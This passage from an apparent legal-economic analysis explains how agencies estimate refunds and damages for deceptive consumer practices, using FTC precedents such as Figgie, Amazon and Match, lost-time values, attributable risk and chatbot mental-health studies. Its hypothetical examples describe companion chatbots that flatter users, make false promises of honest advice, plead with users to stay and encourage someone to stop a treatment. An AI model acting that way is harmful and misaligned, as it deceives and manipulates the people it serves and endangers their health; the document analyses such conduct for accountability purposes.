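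Gugliuzza's expert relied on a customer survey to say that few people were deceived. The trial judge refused to consider the testimony because the expert had not run the survey and nobody could show that it followed accepted methods. Gugliuzza also argued that the 45% of customers who cancelled during the trial period must have known about the charge. But those customers never paid the monthly fee and were not counted in the $36.4 million.

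The trial judge still thought it unfair to assume that the fine print had deceived every paying customer. An FTC expert had testified that it would deceive "most" of them, so the judge took half as a minimum and ordered $18.2 million. The Ninth Circuit held that he could have awarded the full amount and that any error had only helped Gugliuzza. (It sent the judgment back on a separate point, whether Gugliuzza was jointly liable for the company's debts.) The 50% came from a judge's cautious reading of the word "most", so an agency should not treat it as a method of estimation.

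Starting from revenue rather than profit makes a large difference for chatbots, which are expensive to run. If a heavy user pays $20 a month and uses $25 of computing, the company loses $5, but the refund calculation still starts from $20. Suppose the companion app took $12 million from people who joined through the page promising "honest advice," and has already returned $1 million. The starting figure is $11 million. If the company proves with a sound survey that 40% of those customers would have joined without the promise, the figure falls to $6.6 million. Results from the company's own holdout groups might support a similar deduction.

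The presumption of reliance is easier to apply to a sign-up page than to a chatbot's replies. Every new subscriber saw the same promise on the page, but each got different replies. A court may not regard two million private conversations as one widespread misrepresentation. Also, a flattering reply in March cannot have persuaded someone to subscribe in January, though it may have persuaded her to renew in April. For statements made in conversation, an agency would probably have to prove the effect on renewals.

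### Full refunds for a product that had some value

A chatbot company will say that its product was useful. The subscriber who got bad advice about her tablets may also have had hundreds of good answers about recipes and spreadsheets. The agency's best reply is the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Federal Trade Commission v. Figgie International, Inc.* (1993).

Figgie made home heat detectors, which distributors sold through presentations in customers' living rooms. Figgie knew that in fire tests in the 1970s, smoke detectors had nearly always given earlier warning, and heat detectors had often sounded too late for people to escape. Its sales materials still recommended four or five heat detectors for every smoke detector, and customers bought them in that ratio. The court treated this matching ratio as evidence that customers had relied on the sales pitch, although it also held that the presumption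 of reliance made such evidence unnecessary.

The FTC had accepted that heat detectors were worth something. They need no electricity, for example, so one may still work when a smoke detector's battery is dead. Figgie argued that customers should not get all their money back for a product with some value. The Ninth Circuit held that customers were entitled to refunds because of "the fraud in the selling, not the value of the thing sold." It compared Figgie to a merchant who sells rhinestones as diamonds. The merchant's customers should be able to recover the full price, not just the difference between that and a fair price for rhinestones, because they might have bought none if they had known the truth.

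The court added that full refunds would not give customers a windfall, because those who still found their heat detectors useful after seeing corrective advertising could keep them instead of returning them for a refund. This part of the reasoning works less well for a chatbot. Subscribers cannot return six months of conversation, so even a satisfied one has no reason to turn down the money. An agency could ask claimants to confirm that they would not have subscribed had they known the truth, but many people with good claims never fill in a form.

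In *Figgie*, the court also held that a company selling through distributors could owe up to the full amount consumers paid, because section 19 covers what consumers lost and not only what the company gained. Figgie received $7.59 million from its distributors, while consumers paid $49.95 million for 293,824 detectors, at an average of $170 each. The court accepted that average, which came from 127 letters of complaint, because Figgie offered no other evidence. People who subscribe to a chatbot through a phone's app store are in a similar position. If the store keeps 30% of a $20 payment, the company receives $14, but the subscriber has lost $20.

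The Ninth Circuit did reject one part of the trial judge's order, a provision letting the FTC give unclaimed money to non-profit fire safety groups. It ruled that this would punish Figgie without compensating anyone, and that any money left after refunds, notices and administration had to go back to the company.

### What still applies under section 19

*Figgie* was a section 19 case, so the Supreme Court's decision in *AMG* did not affect it. The FTC can still rely on the presumption of reliance and ask for full refunds even when a product had some value. *Commerce Planet* is less secure because it concerned awards under section 13(b), which *AMG* ended. Its reasoning is still useful, but the FTC must now measure the consumers' loss instead of the defendant's gain. The two are usually the same when people buy a subscription directly from the company.

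Courts have moved between sections 13(b) and 19 with little difficulty. Law360 (2022) describes a judge who responded to *AMG* by changing the legal basis of an existing award from section 13(b) to section 19 without recalculating it. The defendant cited *Liu v. SEC*, a 2020 Supreme Court decision on disgorgement, to argue that the award should be limited to net profits, but the judge said *Liu* did not apply to restitution under section 19. In an appeal involving QYK Brands, the FTC (2022) cited *Figgie* and *Commerce Planet* together.

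Section 19 generally reaches back only three years, so an agency that sues late may be unable to recover the earliest payments. *What If . . . Section 19 of the FTC Act*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, points out one advantage of the administrative route, which is used for conduct that no rule covers. The court must treat the Commission's findings of fact as conclusive. In *Figgie* this also worked against the agency, because the trial judge had found that the detectors' value was negligible, and the appeals court said he could not contradict the Commission's finding that they had some. The process was also slow, with the appeals court ruling in 1993 even though the first purchases eligible for refunds dated from 1980.

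A company that breaches an existing settlement with the FTC could also face a refund claim through contempt proceedings. The Ninth Circuit's *Federal Trade Commission v. Success by Media Holdings Inc* (2025) concerned people who returned to multilevel marketing in breach of a 2002 settlement. According to Mondaq, the court upheld a contempt sanction of $7.3 million, equal to their net revenue from the breach. It also rejected their argument that, after *AMG*, the FTC had to exhaust its administrative process before suing for money.

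### Amazon's in-app purchases

When a practice harms only some customers, an agency can't presume that every payment was a loss. Amazon's customers had authorised many of the purchases in children's games, and the company's records did not show who had made each one.

According to Carrier Management (2016), FTC data analyst Julie Miller estimated that Amazon had made $86 million from in-app purchases, that 42% of them were unauthorised, and that the company had already refunded $10 million. These rounded figures give about $36 million in unauthorised charges, or about $26 million after subtracting the refunds. The FTC asked for $26.5 million. Fortune (2016), however, reported the whole $86 million as unauthorised.

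The FTC's calculation favoured Amazon by treating every past refund as a refund of an unauthorised charge. If Amazon had refunded authorised and unauthorised charges in proportion, the remaining injury would have been 42% of $76 million, or about $32 million.

The 42% was harder to defend. Miller had looked at how often purchases failed once Amazon asked for a password, reasoning that a child acting without permission would not know it. But a parent can also mistype or forget a password, or decide the purchase isn't worth the trouble. Judge John Coughenour said in April 2016 that the estimate might be inflated, and in November he rejected the $26.5 million request as too high.

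The judge told Amazon to notify customers and let them claim refunds for a year, rather than substituting a lower percentage as the *Commerce Planet* judge had done. The FTC appealed parts of the case and asked him again for a lump sum. He refused in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting Amazon’s Motion to Stay Monetary Relief*, which put the refunds on hold in February 2017. He wrote that a claims process removed the "inherent uncertainty" of the lump sums both sides had proposed. He also found it curious that the FTC now called the volume of future claims unknowable, after insisting that its own lump sum accurately reflected the injury.

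Both sides later dropped their appeals. The law firm Davis+Gilbert (2021) reported that more than $70 million of charges might be eligible for refunds. That was much more than the FTC had asked for, but it was the total customers could try to claim, not an estimate of their losses.

A claims process gives a more accurate figure only if people remember what happened and respond. Amazon planned to show each customer a list of the charges in question, which would help a parent recognise them. A chatbot company could show a subscriber the date she first tried to cancel and what she paid afterwards. She would find it much harder to say whether flattery had kept her subscribed.

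An agency can also adapt Miller's approach to a chatbot subscription. If the companion app adds a screen that states the price clearly and asks for confirmation, and sign-ups fall by 30%, up to 30% of the earlier sign-ups may have lacked informed consent. This figure is a maximum because an extra screen also deters some people who want to subscribe. Showing a second group an equally long screen without the new information would help measure how many people the extra screen itself deters.

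### Amazon Prime and the use of benefits

The FTC and Amazon avoided an argument over percentages in their 2025 settlement about Prime, Amazon's subscription for fast delivery and other services. Eight days earlier, a judge had ruled that Amazon broke ROSCA by taking customers' billing details before disclosing all the terms, but nobody had decided how many customers joined by mistake. As a rough test, the parties assumed that customers who hardly used Prime probably did not know they had it or did not want it.

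The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalty Judgment* (2025) created a $1.5 billion fund for people who, between June 23, 2019 and June 23, 2025, had signed up through certain pages or had tried and failed to cancel online. It divided them by how many Prime benefits they had used:

| Benefits used in a 12-month period | What the customer had to do | Payment |
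|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer, after joining through one of the listed pages | Nothing | All membership fees, up to $51 |
| 10 or fewer, among the remaining customers | Confirm that she joined unintentionally, failed to cancel, or both | Fees paid, or fees paid after the first failed attempt to cancel, up to $51 |
| More than 10 | Not eligible | None |

If these payments came to less than $1 billion, Amazon had to pay more people automatically, starting with those who had used four benefits, then five, and so on until the total reached $1 billion. Any money left in the fund would go back to Amazon, so the company could have recovered up to $500 million.

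Smith (2025), in *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion, one of the largest FTC settlements*, put the number of affected customers at about 35 million. The fund averages about $43 per customer. Prime cost $14.99 a month in 2025, so the $51 cap on refunds covered less than four months' fees for people who might have been paying for years.

In 2026 a revised order changed these rules so that customers can now qualify with up to 20 benefits and receive up to $200. Lake's *Amazon is cutting checks to millions of customers* reports that all remaining payments are automatic. The FTC (2026) announced additional payments on September 17. According to the FTC, Amazon had sent out more than $845 million by that month, and it must continue until April 2027. If none of those payments exceeded the original cap, at least 16 million people had received one.

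The threshold separating unwilling subscribers from willing ones rose from 3 benefits to 20 for automatic payments, although the customers and their behaviour had not changed. It was a negotiated way to distribute money and did not measure who was deceived. Some people who wanted Prime will get a refund, and some whom Amazon tricked will not, because they ordered often and benefited from free delivery without realising they were paying for it. But automatic payment reaches people who would have ignored a claim form, and for small sums that is probably worth the loss of accuracy.

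Applying this test to a chatbot could exclude the people the chatbot harmed most. Low use is a reasonable sign that someone never meant to subscribe or forgot they had, but if a chatbot makes people dependent, heavy use may be part of the injury. The subscriber in the opening example opened the app most evenings, so if each session counted as a benefit, she would have received nothing under either version of the order. An agency could use low activity to find people who were enrolled without their consent, and look separately for those who had tried to cancel. Amazon's original order covered this second group only for the period after their first failed attempt. Her claim should start at the same point, and a $200 cap would cover the full $120.

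### Messages that sell subscriptions

The dating industry offers the closest precedents for a chatbot that talks people into paying. In 2014 the FTC sued JDI Dating, an English company with 18 dating websites. The agency alleged that people who created a free profile soon received messages that appeared to come from interested members nearby. To answer, they had to buy a subscription for $10 to $30 a month. The senders were almost always fake profiles that JDI called "Virtual Cupids," and a computer generated their messages. The company settled for $616,165.

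In that business model, the deception was closely tied to the payment, because a user who got a false message had to pay to reply. A companion chatbot could work similarly if it hinted that it had something private to tell the user and then showed her a screen with the price of the premium version. An agency would have a good argument for counting every upgrade made from that screen. But the app's users would know they were talking to a program, so the false statement would have to be about something else, such as what the premium version offers.

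The FTC and several states brought a similar case in 2016 against the operators of Ashley Madison, a site for people seeking affairs. They alleged that the company had used fake profiles of women to turn free users into paying ones, and that it had lured 19 million Americans this way. The case ended in a settlement with a $17.5 million judgment, but the settlement also covered a data breach that exposed the details of 36 million accounts, so the sum is a poor measure of the value of the fake profiles alone. The company had to pay only about $1.66 million because of its finances. An agency suing a young AI company with large debts might also struggle to collect the full judgment, however carefully it estimated consumers' losses.

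Neither case gives a method for calculating how many purchases the messages caused. The FTC's 2019 complaint against Match, which runs Match.com, came closer to providing one. When someone with a free account received a message, Match sent them an advertisement such as "You caught his eye," and they had to subscribe to read the message. The FTC alleged that Match sent these advertisements even when it had flagged the sender as a likely fraud. By Match's own analysis, people bought 499,691 subscriptions within 24 hours of receiving such an advertisement between June 2016 and May 2018.

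That count is a good way to find possible victims, but it overstates the sales that the advertisements caused, because it includes people who would have subscribed anyway or who were answering a genuine message. Suppose 1% of people subscribed within a day of a suspect advertisement, and 0.6% of similar users subscribed on a day without one. The suspect advertisements would then have caused 40% of the counted sales, or about 200,000. The count can also miss some losses, because it leaves out people who took more than 24 hours to subscribe.

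Match's own procedures provide a basis for a better comparison. The FTC alleged that Match withheld flagged messages from paying subscribers until it finished checking for fraud. In the but-for world, it would have done the same for free users. An agency with the logs could compare users who got an advertisement about a flagged message with users who got none that day, matched on how recently they had joined and how often they logged in.

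The claims about these advertisements never produced a refund. In 2022 a federal judge in Texas dismissed them under section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for content that others provide. Both claims relied only on section 5 of the FTC Act, so after *AMG* the FTC could not have used them to obtain refunds directly anyway. In 2025 Match settled the remaining claims for $14 million. Those claims concerned its guarantee to subscribers, its treatment of people who disputed charges, and its cancellation process.

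A chatbot company would have a weaker defence under section 230 than Match. Strangers wrote the suspect messages on Match, but the company's own model generates a chatbot's replies, as JDI's computers generated its messages. Courts have not settled how section 230 applies to AI-generated text, so an agency would be wise to include a claim that doesn't depend on that question, such as one about cancellation.

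### Cleo AI and the price premium

The FTC's settlement with Cleo AI shows how such a claim can produce refunds from an AI company. Cleo's chatbot app helps people manage their money, and the company sells subscriptions that include cash advances. In March 2025 the FTC alleged that Cleo had promised advances of up to hundreds of dollars, but that almost nobody could get the advertised maximum. It also alleged that people had to pay extra to get money as quickly as advertised, and that Cleo stopped customers from cancelling while they still owed it money. Cleo agreed to pay $17 million for refunds, which began to reach customers in 2026. The case concerned advertising and billing, and did not depend on what the chatbot said.

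Many of Cleo's customers did receive an advance for their fees, though a smaller one than advertised. *Figgie* would allow the FTC to seek everything they paid. A court might instead ask how much less the service was worth than the advertisements claimed, particularly in a state case where *Figgie* is not binding. The usual measure is a price premium, the difference between what people paid and what the product would have cost without the false claim.

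Suppose the companion app costs $20 a month but would have sold for $15 without its promise of honest advice. A customer who stayed for eight months overpaid by $5 a month and lost $40, compared with a full refund of $160. An economist can estimate the $15 from the prices of similar apps that make no such promise. The economist can also run a conjoint survey, in which people choose between products with different features and prices, and infer from their choices how much each feature is worth to them.

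The method assumes that everyone would still have bought the product at the lower price, but some people would not have wanted a flattering chatbot at any price. For example, of 100 subscribers who each pay $20 a month, perhaps only 70 would have subscribed if the company had told the truth and charged $15.

| Method | Calculation | Refund for one month |
|---|---|---|
| Premium for everyone | 100 × $5 | $500 |
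| Premium for those who would still buy, full refund for the others | 70 × $5 + 30 × $20 | $950 |
| Full refund for everyone | 100 × $20 | $2,000 |

The middle figure is the best estimate if the agency has good evidence of how people would have behaved. It still leaves out any benefit the 30 received, which *Figgie* would not deduct. Without such evidence, an agency relying on *Figgie* can start with $2,000 and leave the company to prove any reduction.

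The honest price of a chatbot is hard to estimate. ChatGPT Plus, Claude Pro and Google's equivalent all launched at about $20 a month although the products differ, so market prices may be little help in valuing any one trait. A survey may show that users value honest advice at $8 a month, but the company might have lowered its price by only $3, or not at all, if competitors charged the same. Courts in private class actions have rejected some surveys for measuring what buyers would pay while ignoring what sellers would charge. A defendant can use the same objection to argue that the premium was zero.

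An agency should answer that buyers can lose money even when the price premium is zero. Even if the price would have stayed at $20 without the lie, people who would have refused to pay that for a flattering chatbot paid it because they were deceived. The price premium works best for claims that make a product somewhat more valuable to nearly everyone, such as a longer memory or faster replies, and poorly for claims that determine whether people buy at all.

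### When the chatbot is free

All these methods start with a payment, and most people who use chatbots pay nothing. If ten million people use a free chatbot that gives bad medical advice, net revenue from them is zero, and so is the refund. The presumption of reliance doesn't help, because there is no purchase to attribute to the deception. An agency should still check whether free users later subscribed, as the dating sites' users did, or bought something on the chatbot's recommendation. Losses on those recommended purchases may be recoverable even though a different company received the money.

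Some free chatbots earn money from advertising, and OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in 2026. Taking that revenue instead may seem natural. The company earned it by holding people's attention, and if it did so unlawfully, letting it keep the money rewards the violation. The amount is also in the company's accounts, so the agency would not have to ask users what their time was worth.

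Under section 19, however, the FTC would probably lose this argument. Advertisers paid the money and may have got what they paid for, while users lost something else. *Figgie* says that when a company's receipts exceed the redress due to consumers, giving the excess to the government is a punishment section 19 does not allow. An agency could respond that the money would go to users, not to the government, but it would still need to prove that users lost that much.

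State law may allow agencies to recover more, and Florida and California are already seeking OpenAI's profits. Even where a state court can order a company to surrender its gains, the agency should claim only the part that the unlawful practice produced. Suppose a free chatbot earns $1 a month in advertising from each of ten million users, and a holdout group shows that 8% of their time results from manipulative pleas to stay. If revenue rises in proportion to time, the pleas account for $800,000 of the $10 million earned each month. An equal split would give each user only 8 cents, so a state would do better to send the money to those who stayed longest after a plea, or to a consumer fund if its law permits.

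Advertising revenue is also a poor measure of harm, because advertisers pay for the chance to sell something, regardless of what the user might otherwise have done with the time. A chatbot might earn 5 cents from an evening that kept a student from sleeping before an exam, and the same 5 cents from someone who was bored, enjoyed the conversation and may have lost less than that.

Other gains are even harder to express in dollars. A company can use free users' conversations to improve its models, and a large number of users helps it attract investors. In some privacy cases, the FTC has ordered companies to delete what they built with users' data. Its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo app, required the company to delete facial recognition models developed with users' photos. A similar order could make a chatbot company delete a model trained on conversations it obtained by deception,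 but would not compensate the users.

To get money for people who paid nothing, an agency has to put a value on what they lost. The FTC has settled at least one case on that basis. Credit Karma, whose service is free, agreed in 2022 to pay $3 million for consumers who had wasted time applying for credit offers.

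## Valuing lost time, dependence and harm to health, net of benefits

Credit Karma shows people their credit scores and recommends credit cards. The FTC (2022) alleged that between February 2018 and April 2021 the company told many users they were "pre-approved" for a card or had "90% odds" of getting one. For many of these offers, lenders turned down almost a third of applicants. Those people wasted their time, and the lenders' credit checks lowered some of their scores. The agency also alleged that Credit Karma knew from its own A/B tests that "pre-approved" attracted more clicks than "excellent" odds. In a statement carried by Black Enterprise, Credit Karma said it fundamentally disagreed with the allegations and had settled to put the matter behind it.

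The FTC sent notices to 497,425 people who might be owed money. About one in ten, or 50,994 people, filed a valid claim, and the FTC paid them just over $2.5 million, about $49 each. If everyone who got a notice had claimed, the $3 million settlement would have paid about $6 each. Neither amount measures how long an application took, and because the company settled, no court decided whether lost time alone can support a refund. People seldom complain about lost time. The FTC had received about 30 complaints about the offers in the five years before it announced the case, and nearly 900 in the five months after.

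Chatbot logs record how long each person spent in a conversation, so an agency can start with actual hours and then needs a dollar value for each hour. The FTC (2024) calculated a value for consumers' time when it issued its "click-to-cancel" rule, which required companies to make cancelling a subscription as easy as signing up. It multiplied the average US wage of $31.48 an hour by 82%, because a review of travel studies had found that people value travel time at about that share of their wage. At the resulting rate of $25.81 an hour, replacing a six-minute phone call with an online cancellation of a minute or less saves a consumer between $2.17 and $2.39.

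A federal appeals court struck the rule down in July 2025 because the FTC had not carried out a preliminary regulatory analysis that the FTC Act requires, according to Subscription Insider's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Click-to-Cancel Vacatur*. Gibson Dunn's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Eighth Circuit Vacatur* (2026) reports that the agency restored its older, narrower rule in February 2026 and asked for comments on a new one on March 11. The court did not object to the $25.81 figure, so an agency can still cite it as a reasoned estimate, though no court has to accept it.

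An estimate of harm can be inflated by assuming that everyone had the worst experience. The FTC estimated that consumers would gain between $662 million and $5.3 billion from the rule in the first year. About 86% of the higher figure came from subscriptions sold in person, such as gym memberships, which made up only 4% of cancellations. The FTC had read complaints from people who struggled to leave their gyms, and for the high estimate it assumed that each of these 14.6 million cancellations would otherwise take four one-hour attempts and lead to three unwanted payments of $70. An agency that applied the worst chatbot complaint in its files to every user would inflate its estimate in the same way, and the company's expert would quickly find the assumption.

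For the subscriber in the opening example, an hour in the app on each of 130 evenings would come to $3,355 at the FTC's rate, about 28 times the $120 she paid in fees. That sum assumes she got nothing from any of those hours.

### Separating wanted from unwanted use

The best evidence on how much of their screen time people don't want comes from social media. In *Digital addiction* (2026), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song describe a 2020 experiment in which they used an app to track the phone use of about 2,000 American adults. They divide addiction into habit formation, in which using something today makes a person use it more tomorrow, and self-control problems, in which a person plans to use less and then doesn't.

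To measure habit, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their social media use over three weeks. Use fell by 39%, or 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments ended, these participants still used social media for 12 minutes a day less than the control group. To measure self-control, the researchers gave other participants a tool for setting daily limits on their own apps, which took effect the next day. Setting limits was optional, but 89% did so, and the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day. On average, people would pay $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks, which they would have no reason to do if they were content with their use.

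Using these results and an economic model, the researchers estimated that people would use social media 31% less, or an average of 48 fewer minutes a day, if they had no self-control problems. The limits reduced use by less than this, partly because people underestimated how much they would use their phones and so were overconfident when setting their limits. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

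Allcott and colleagues also estimated, under simplifying assumptions, that the unwanted time cost the average user $4.62 over three weeks, or about $20.3 billion a year for all American users. Three weeks at 48 minutes a day is 16.8 hours, so the loss is roughly 28 cents an hour. At the FTC's rate of $25.81 an hour, the same time would be worth $434, more than ninety times as much.

The two figures measure different losses. The FTC's rate suits time that gives a consumer nothing in return, such as waiting on hold or filling in an application that was never likely to succeed. Someone who stays on an app longer than she meant to usually gets some enjoyment from it, so her loss is only the difference between that enjoyment and what she would have got from doing something else she preferred. She loses almost nothing in the first unwanted minute, because it was nearly worth her while, but the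 loss per minute grows as she stays longer. An agency should therefore use the higher rate for the minutes a subscriber spent looking for the cancellation link, and a much lower one for most of the evenings she spent talking to the chatbot. It can justify a higher value for particular hours if it can show what they displaced, such as sleep before a shift.

The social media percentages don't apply to chatbots. The researchers recruited volunteers aged 18 to 64 through Facebook advertisements and ran the experiment at the start of the pandemic, before short videos spread across the platforms. When they reweighted the sample to match the US population, the estimated effect grew.

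An agency could repeat the method on the product it is investigating. Allcott and colleagues suggest calling a feature addictive if people would choose in advance to do without it, and merely engaging if it makes them want to spend more time in future. To apply this test, investigators could have the company switch off the pleas to stay for a random group of subscribers, and ask all subscribers each evening how long they want to spend in the app the next day. Suppose people who get the pleas spend 50 minutes a day, 20 more than they said they wanted, and people who don't get them spend 38 minutes, 12 more than they said they wanted. The pleas then cause 12 extra minutes a day, 8 of them unwanted. The other 12 unwanted minutes would have happened without the pleas.

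Low use of a company's time limits isn't good evidence that its users are content, though the company may cite it in its defense. Most large platforms offer such tools, and Allcott and colleagues say that people rarely use them partly because the companies bury them in settings menus. In the experiment, where people were guided through the steps by a survey, nearly nine in ten set limits.

### Counting extra cases of illness

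For harm to health, the agency has to find the number of cases that would not have happened in the but-for world:

**extra cases = exposed users × (risk with exposure − risk without exposure)**

In the earlier example, 10,400 subscribers stopped a treatment after the companion chatbot encouraged them to, and 2,600 of them would not otherwise have stopped. The agency has to apply the formula again to estimate how much illness this caused. If going without the treatment for a year raises the risk of a heart attack or stroke from 1% to 1.5%, the chatbot caused 2,600 × 0.5%, or 13 cases. About 156 of the 10,400 would have a heart attack or stroke that year at a risk of 1.5%, so counting all of those cases would exaggerate the harm twelvefold.

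Medical studies often report relative risk (RR), which is the risk with exposure divided by the risk without it. From this an agency can work out the attributable fraction, the share of cases among exposed people that the exposure caused:

**attributable fraction = (RR − 1) / RR**

Suppose a million people use a chatbot, and 1,000 of them would have developed severe depression without it. If the relative risk is 1.2, there are 1,200 cases. The attributable fraction is 0.2 / 1.2, or one-sixth, so the chatbot caused 200 of the 1,200. Medical records don't show which 200. For a patient picked at random from the 1,200, the chance that the chatbot caused her depression is about 17%, and in a private lawsuit she would normally have to show that it was more than 50%.

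| Relative risk | Cases (1,000 expected) | Caused by the exposure | Chance that a given case was caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1,200 | 200 | 17% |
| 1.5 | 1,500 | 500 | 33% |
| 2 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 4 | 4,000 | 3,000 | 75% |

With a relative risk of 1.2, all 1,200 patients could sue and lose on this evidence, even though the company had made 200 of them ill. A public agency can act on the total harm, but it still has trouble deciding whom to pay. If each case costs $30,000 in treatment and lost earnings, the harm is $6 million. Dividing that equally among the 1,200 patients would give each of them $5,000, so the 200 would recover a sixth of their losses and the other 1,000 would be paid for an illness they would have had anyway.

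The formula can also miss people who would have fallen ill anyway, but later. The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins pointed out in 1988 that an exposure may bring an illness forward. If a chatbot triggers a breakdown in March that would otherwise have happened in November, a count for the whole year shows no extra case, even though the patient lost eight months of good health.

Confounding can also easily produce a relative risk as low as 1.2. If people who are already unwell are somewhat more likely to use a chatbot heavily, heavy users will have more illness even if the chatbot has no effect on them. An agency relying on an effect of this size would need a randomised comparison or a very good natural experiment.

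### Putting a value on health

Economists measure illness in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as 1, and a year in poor health counts as a fraction. If six months of depression lower a person's quality of life from 0.9 to 0.7, she loses half of 0.2, or 0.1 QALY. An agency can use QALYs to add a few long illnesses to many short ones before putting a monetary value on either.

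US agencies usually start from the value of a statistical life when they set a price. This figure comes from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death, or the extra wages they demand for small increases, and is not a price for a particular person. If each of 100,000 people would pay $137 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation adopted $13.7 million for analyses in 2024 prices and applies the same value to everyone regardless of income.

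The department values nonfatal injuries as fractions of that amount. A minor injury is valued at 0.3% (about $41,000) and a serious one at 10.5% (about $1.4 million). These categories come from road accidents, so an agency would have to argue about which one a psychotic episode resembles.

An economist can also convert the value of a life into a value per year. Spread over 40 remaining years, with later years discounted at 2% annually, $13.7 million is about $500,000 a year. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, a non-profit that assesses American drug prices, uses a much lower range of $100,000 to $150,000 per QALY, because it considers what a health system should spend, not what people would pay to protect themselves. The six months of depression in the example are worth $50,000 at the first value and $10,000 at the bottom of the institute's range. An agency should present both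 figures, because one alone would hide the fivefold difference.

These values are meant for weighing risks before any harm occurs, so they suit the unfairness test, in which the agency compares likely injury with benefits. They also help the agency decide which cases to bring. They are a poor basis for compensating individuals. A family whose son has died would not have accepted $13.7 million for his life, and the government does not claim otherwise. Where a state's law allows damages, its courts would look at the medical bills, lost earnings and suffering in the particular case.

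### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

The largest published numbers on chatbots and mental health come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It estimates that in a given week 0.07% of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The groups overlap. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so Platformer put the groups at 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other two.

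Multiplying 1.2 million by some value per person would not measure damage. OpenAI points out that mental distress exists in every society, so any product with 800 million users will have many people in crisis among them. In a US government survey for 2023, about 5% of adults said they had seriously thought about suicide during the year. That figure can't be compared directly with the 1.2 million, because it covers a year rather than a week and comes from a confidential questionnaire, but it does show how much distress there would be without any chatbot.

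The totals can also rise because more people use the product, even if it has become no more harmful. In February 2026 OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million. If the October shares still held, that would mean 1.35 million people a week with signs of suicidal planning, 150,000 more than before. An agency also can't add up the weekly totals, because someone in crisis for two months would be counted eight or nine times.

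The useful quantity for damages is the difference in outcomes between a flattering version of the chatbot and an honest one. If 0.15% of users showed signs of suicidal planning with the flattering version and 0.14% would have done so with the honest one, the flattery accounts for 0.01% of 800 million users, or 80,000 people. Probably no current classifier can measure a gap that small. OpenAI warns that small changes in method can greatly alter its estimates.

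The chatbot's treatment of people already in distress is easier to measure. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 cut the rate of unsatisfactory replies in conversations about self-harm and suicide by 65%. If the older version had given such a reply to 10% of the 1.2 million people in that group each week, the update would have cut that to 3.5%, and 78,000 fewer people a week would have received one. The agency would still have to show how those replies affected people before it could call this injury. "Unsatisfactory" means only that a reply did not fully comply with OpenAI's guidelines, and the clinicians who rated replies for the company agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

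Researchers at other companies face the same gap between risk and harm. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) grades real conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service, by how far they could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. At the severe end, users hand over their moral judgment or many of their decisions to the AI. A separate scale grades how vulnerable the user seems, up to someone in acute crisis. A severe grade doesn't establish that the user acted on the conversation. An agency could use such grades to decide which users to contact, then ask them or their doctors what happened next.

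### Trials of loneliness and dependence

In the best-known trial of chatbots and loneliness, Cathy Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI (2025) gave 981 people access to ChatGPT for four weeks and asked them to use it for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Both voices seemed at first to do better than text on loneliness and dependence, but the advantage shrank among people who used them a lot. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier but somewhat less dependent on the chatbot than open-ended ones did.

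Reports of the trial focused on another result, that people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. An agency should be careful with this result because the researchers randomised the voice and the topic but let participants choose how long to talk, and lonely people may have talked for longer. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether having one was better or worse than having none.

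Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano (2025) did include such a comparison. For 21 days, 183 people spent ten minutes a day either talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games. The chatbot had no significant effect on their social lives or relationships. This is mildly reassuring about light use by ordinary adults, but a trial this small would miss an effect confined to one user in a hundred.

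Kirk and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing a design choice in a set of trials with 3,532 people. They varied how strongly a language model sought a relationship with the user and assigned people to the different versions. A moderately relationship-seeking model produced more attachment than either extreme. People went on wanting to use the chatbots, but a month of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health. An agency needs this kind of evidence for a claim of addictive design, because the researchers changed the trait and left the rest of the product alone. The lack of discernible benefit also means that a company can't assume returning users are better off.

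Other trials found that chatbots help. De Freitas and colleagues, for example, found that talking to an AI companion reduces loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. The relief recurred over a week of daily use. But they measured loneliness around each conversation, so their results don't show whether users would be less lonely after a year.

In a trial published in 2026, Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues had roughly 300 first-term university students exchange daily messages for two weeks with either a randomly chosen fellow student or a supportive chatbot, or else write a short journal entry. Students who wrote to a fellow student became less lonely, while the chatbot did about as well as the journal. This suggests that users lose little when a chatbot replaces a journal but may end up lonelier when it replaces a friend.

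The strongest benefits come from a chatbot built for treatment. Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Among those with depression, symptoms fell by 51% on average after four weeks, a much larger improvement than in the group still waiting for access. Therabot's makers trained it on conversations written for therapy, and staff watched for signs of danger, so a company selling a general companion could not claim these results for its own product. The results do make it hard to argue that emotional conversation with a machine is harmful in itself.

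An agency cannot take a loss per user from these trials and multiply it by two million. The average effects over a few weeks are small and differ in direction. None of the trials followed people for the half-year or more over which the subscriber in the example grew attached, and ethical rules would keep researchers from giving a chatbot known to encourage delusions to people at risk of psychosis. There may therefore never be randomised evidence on the most serious harms, and an agency would have to rely on the company's holdout groups, medical records and careful accounts of individual cases.

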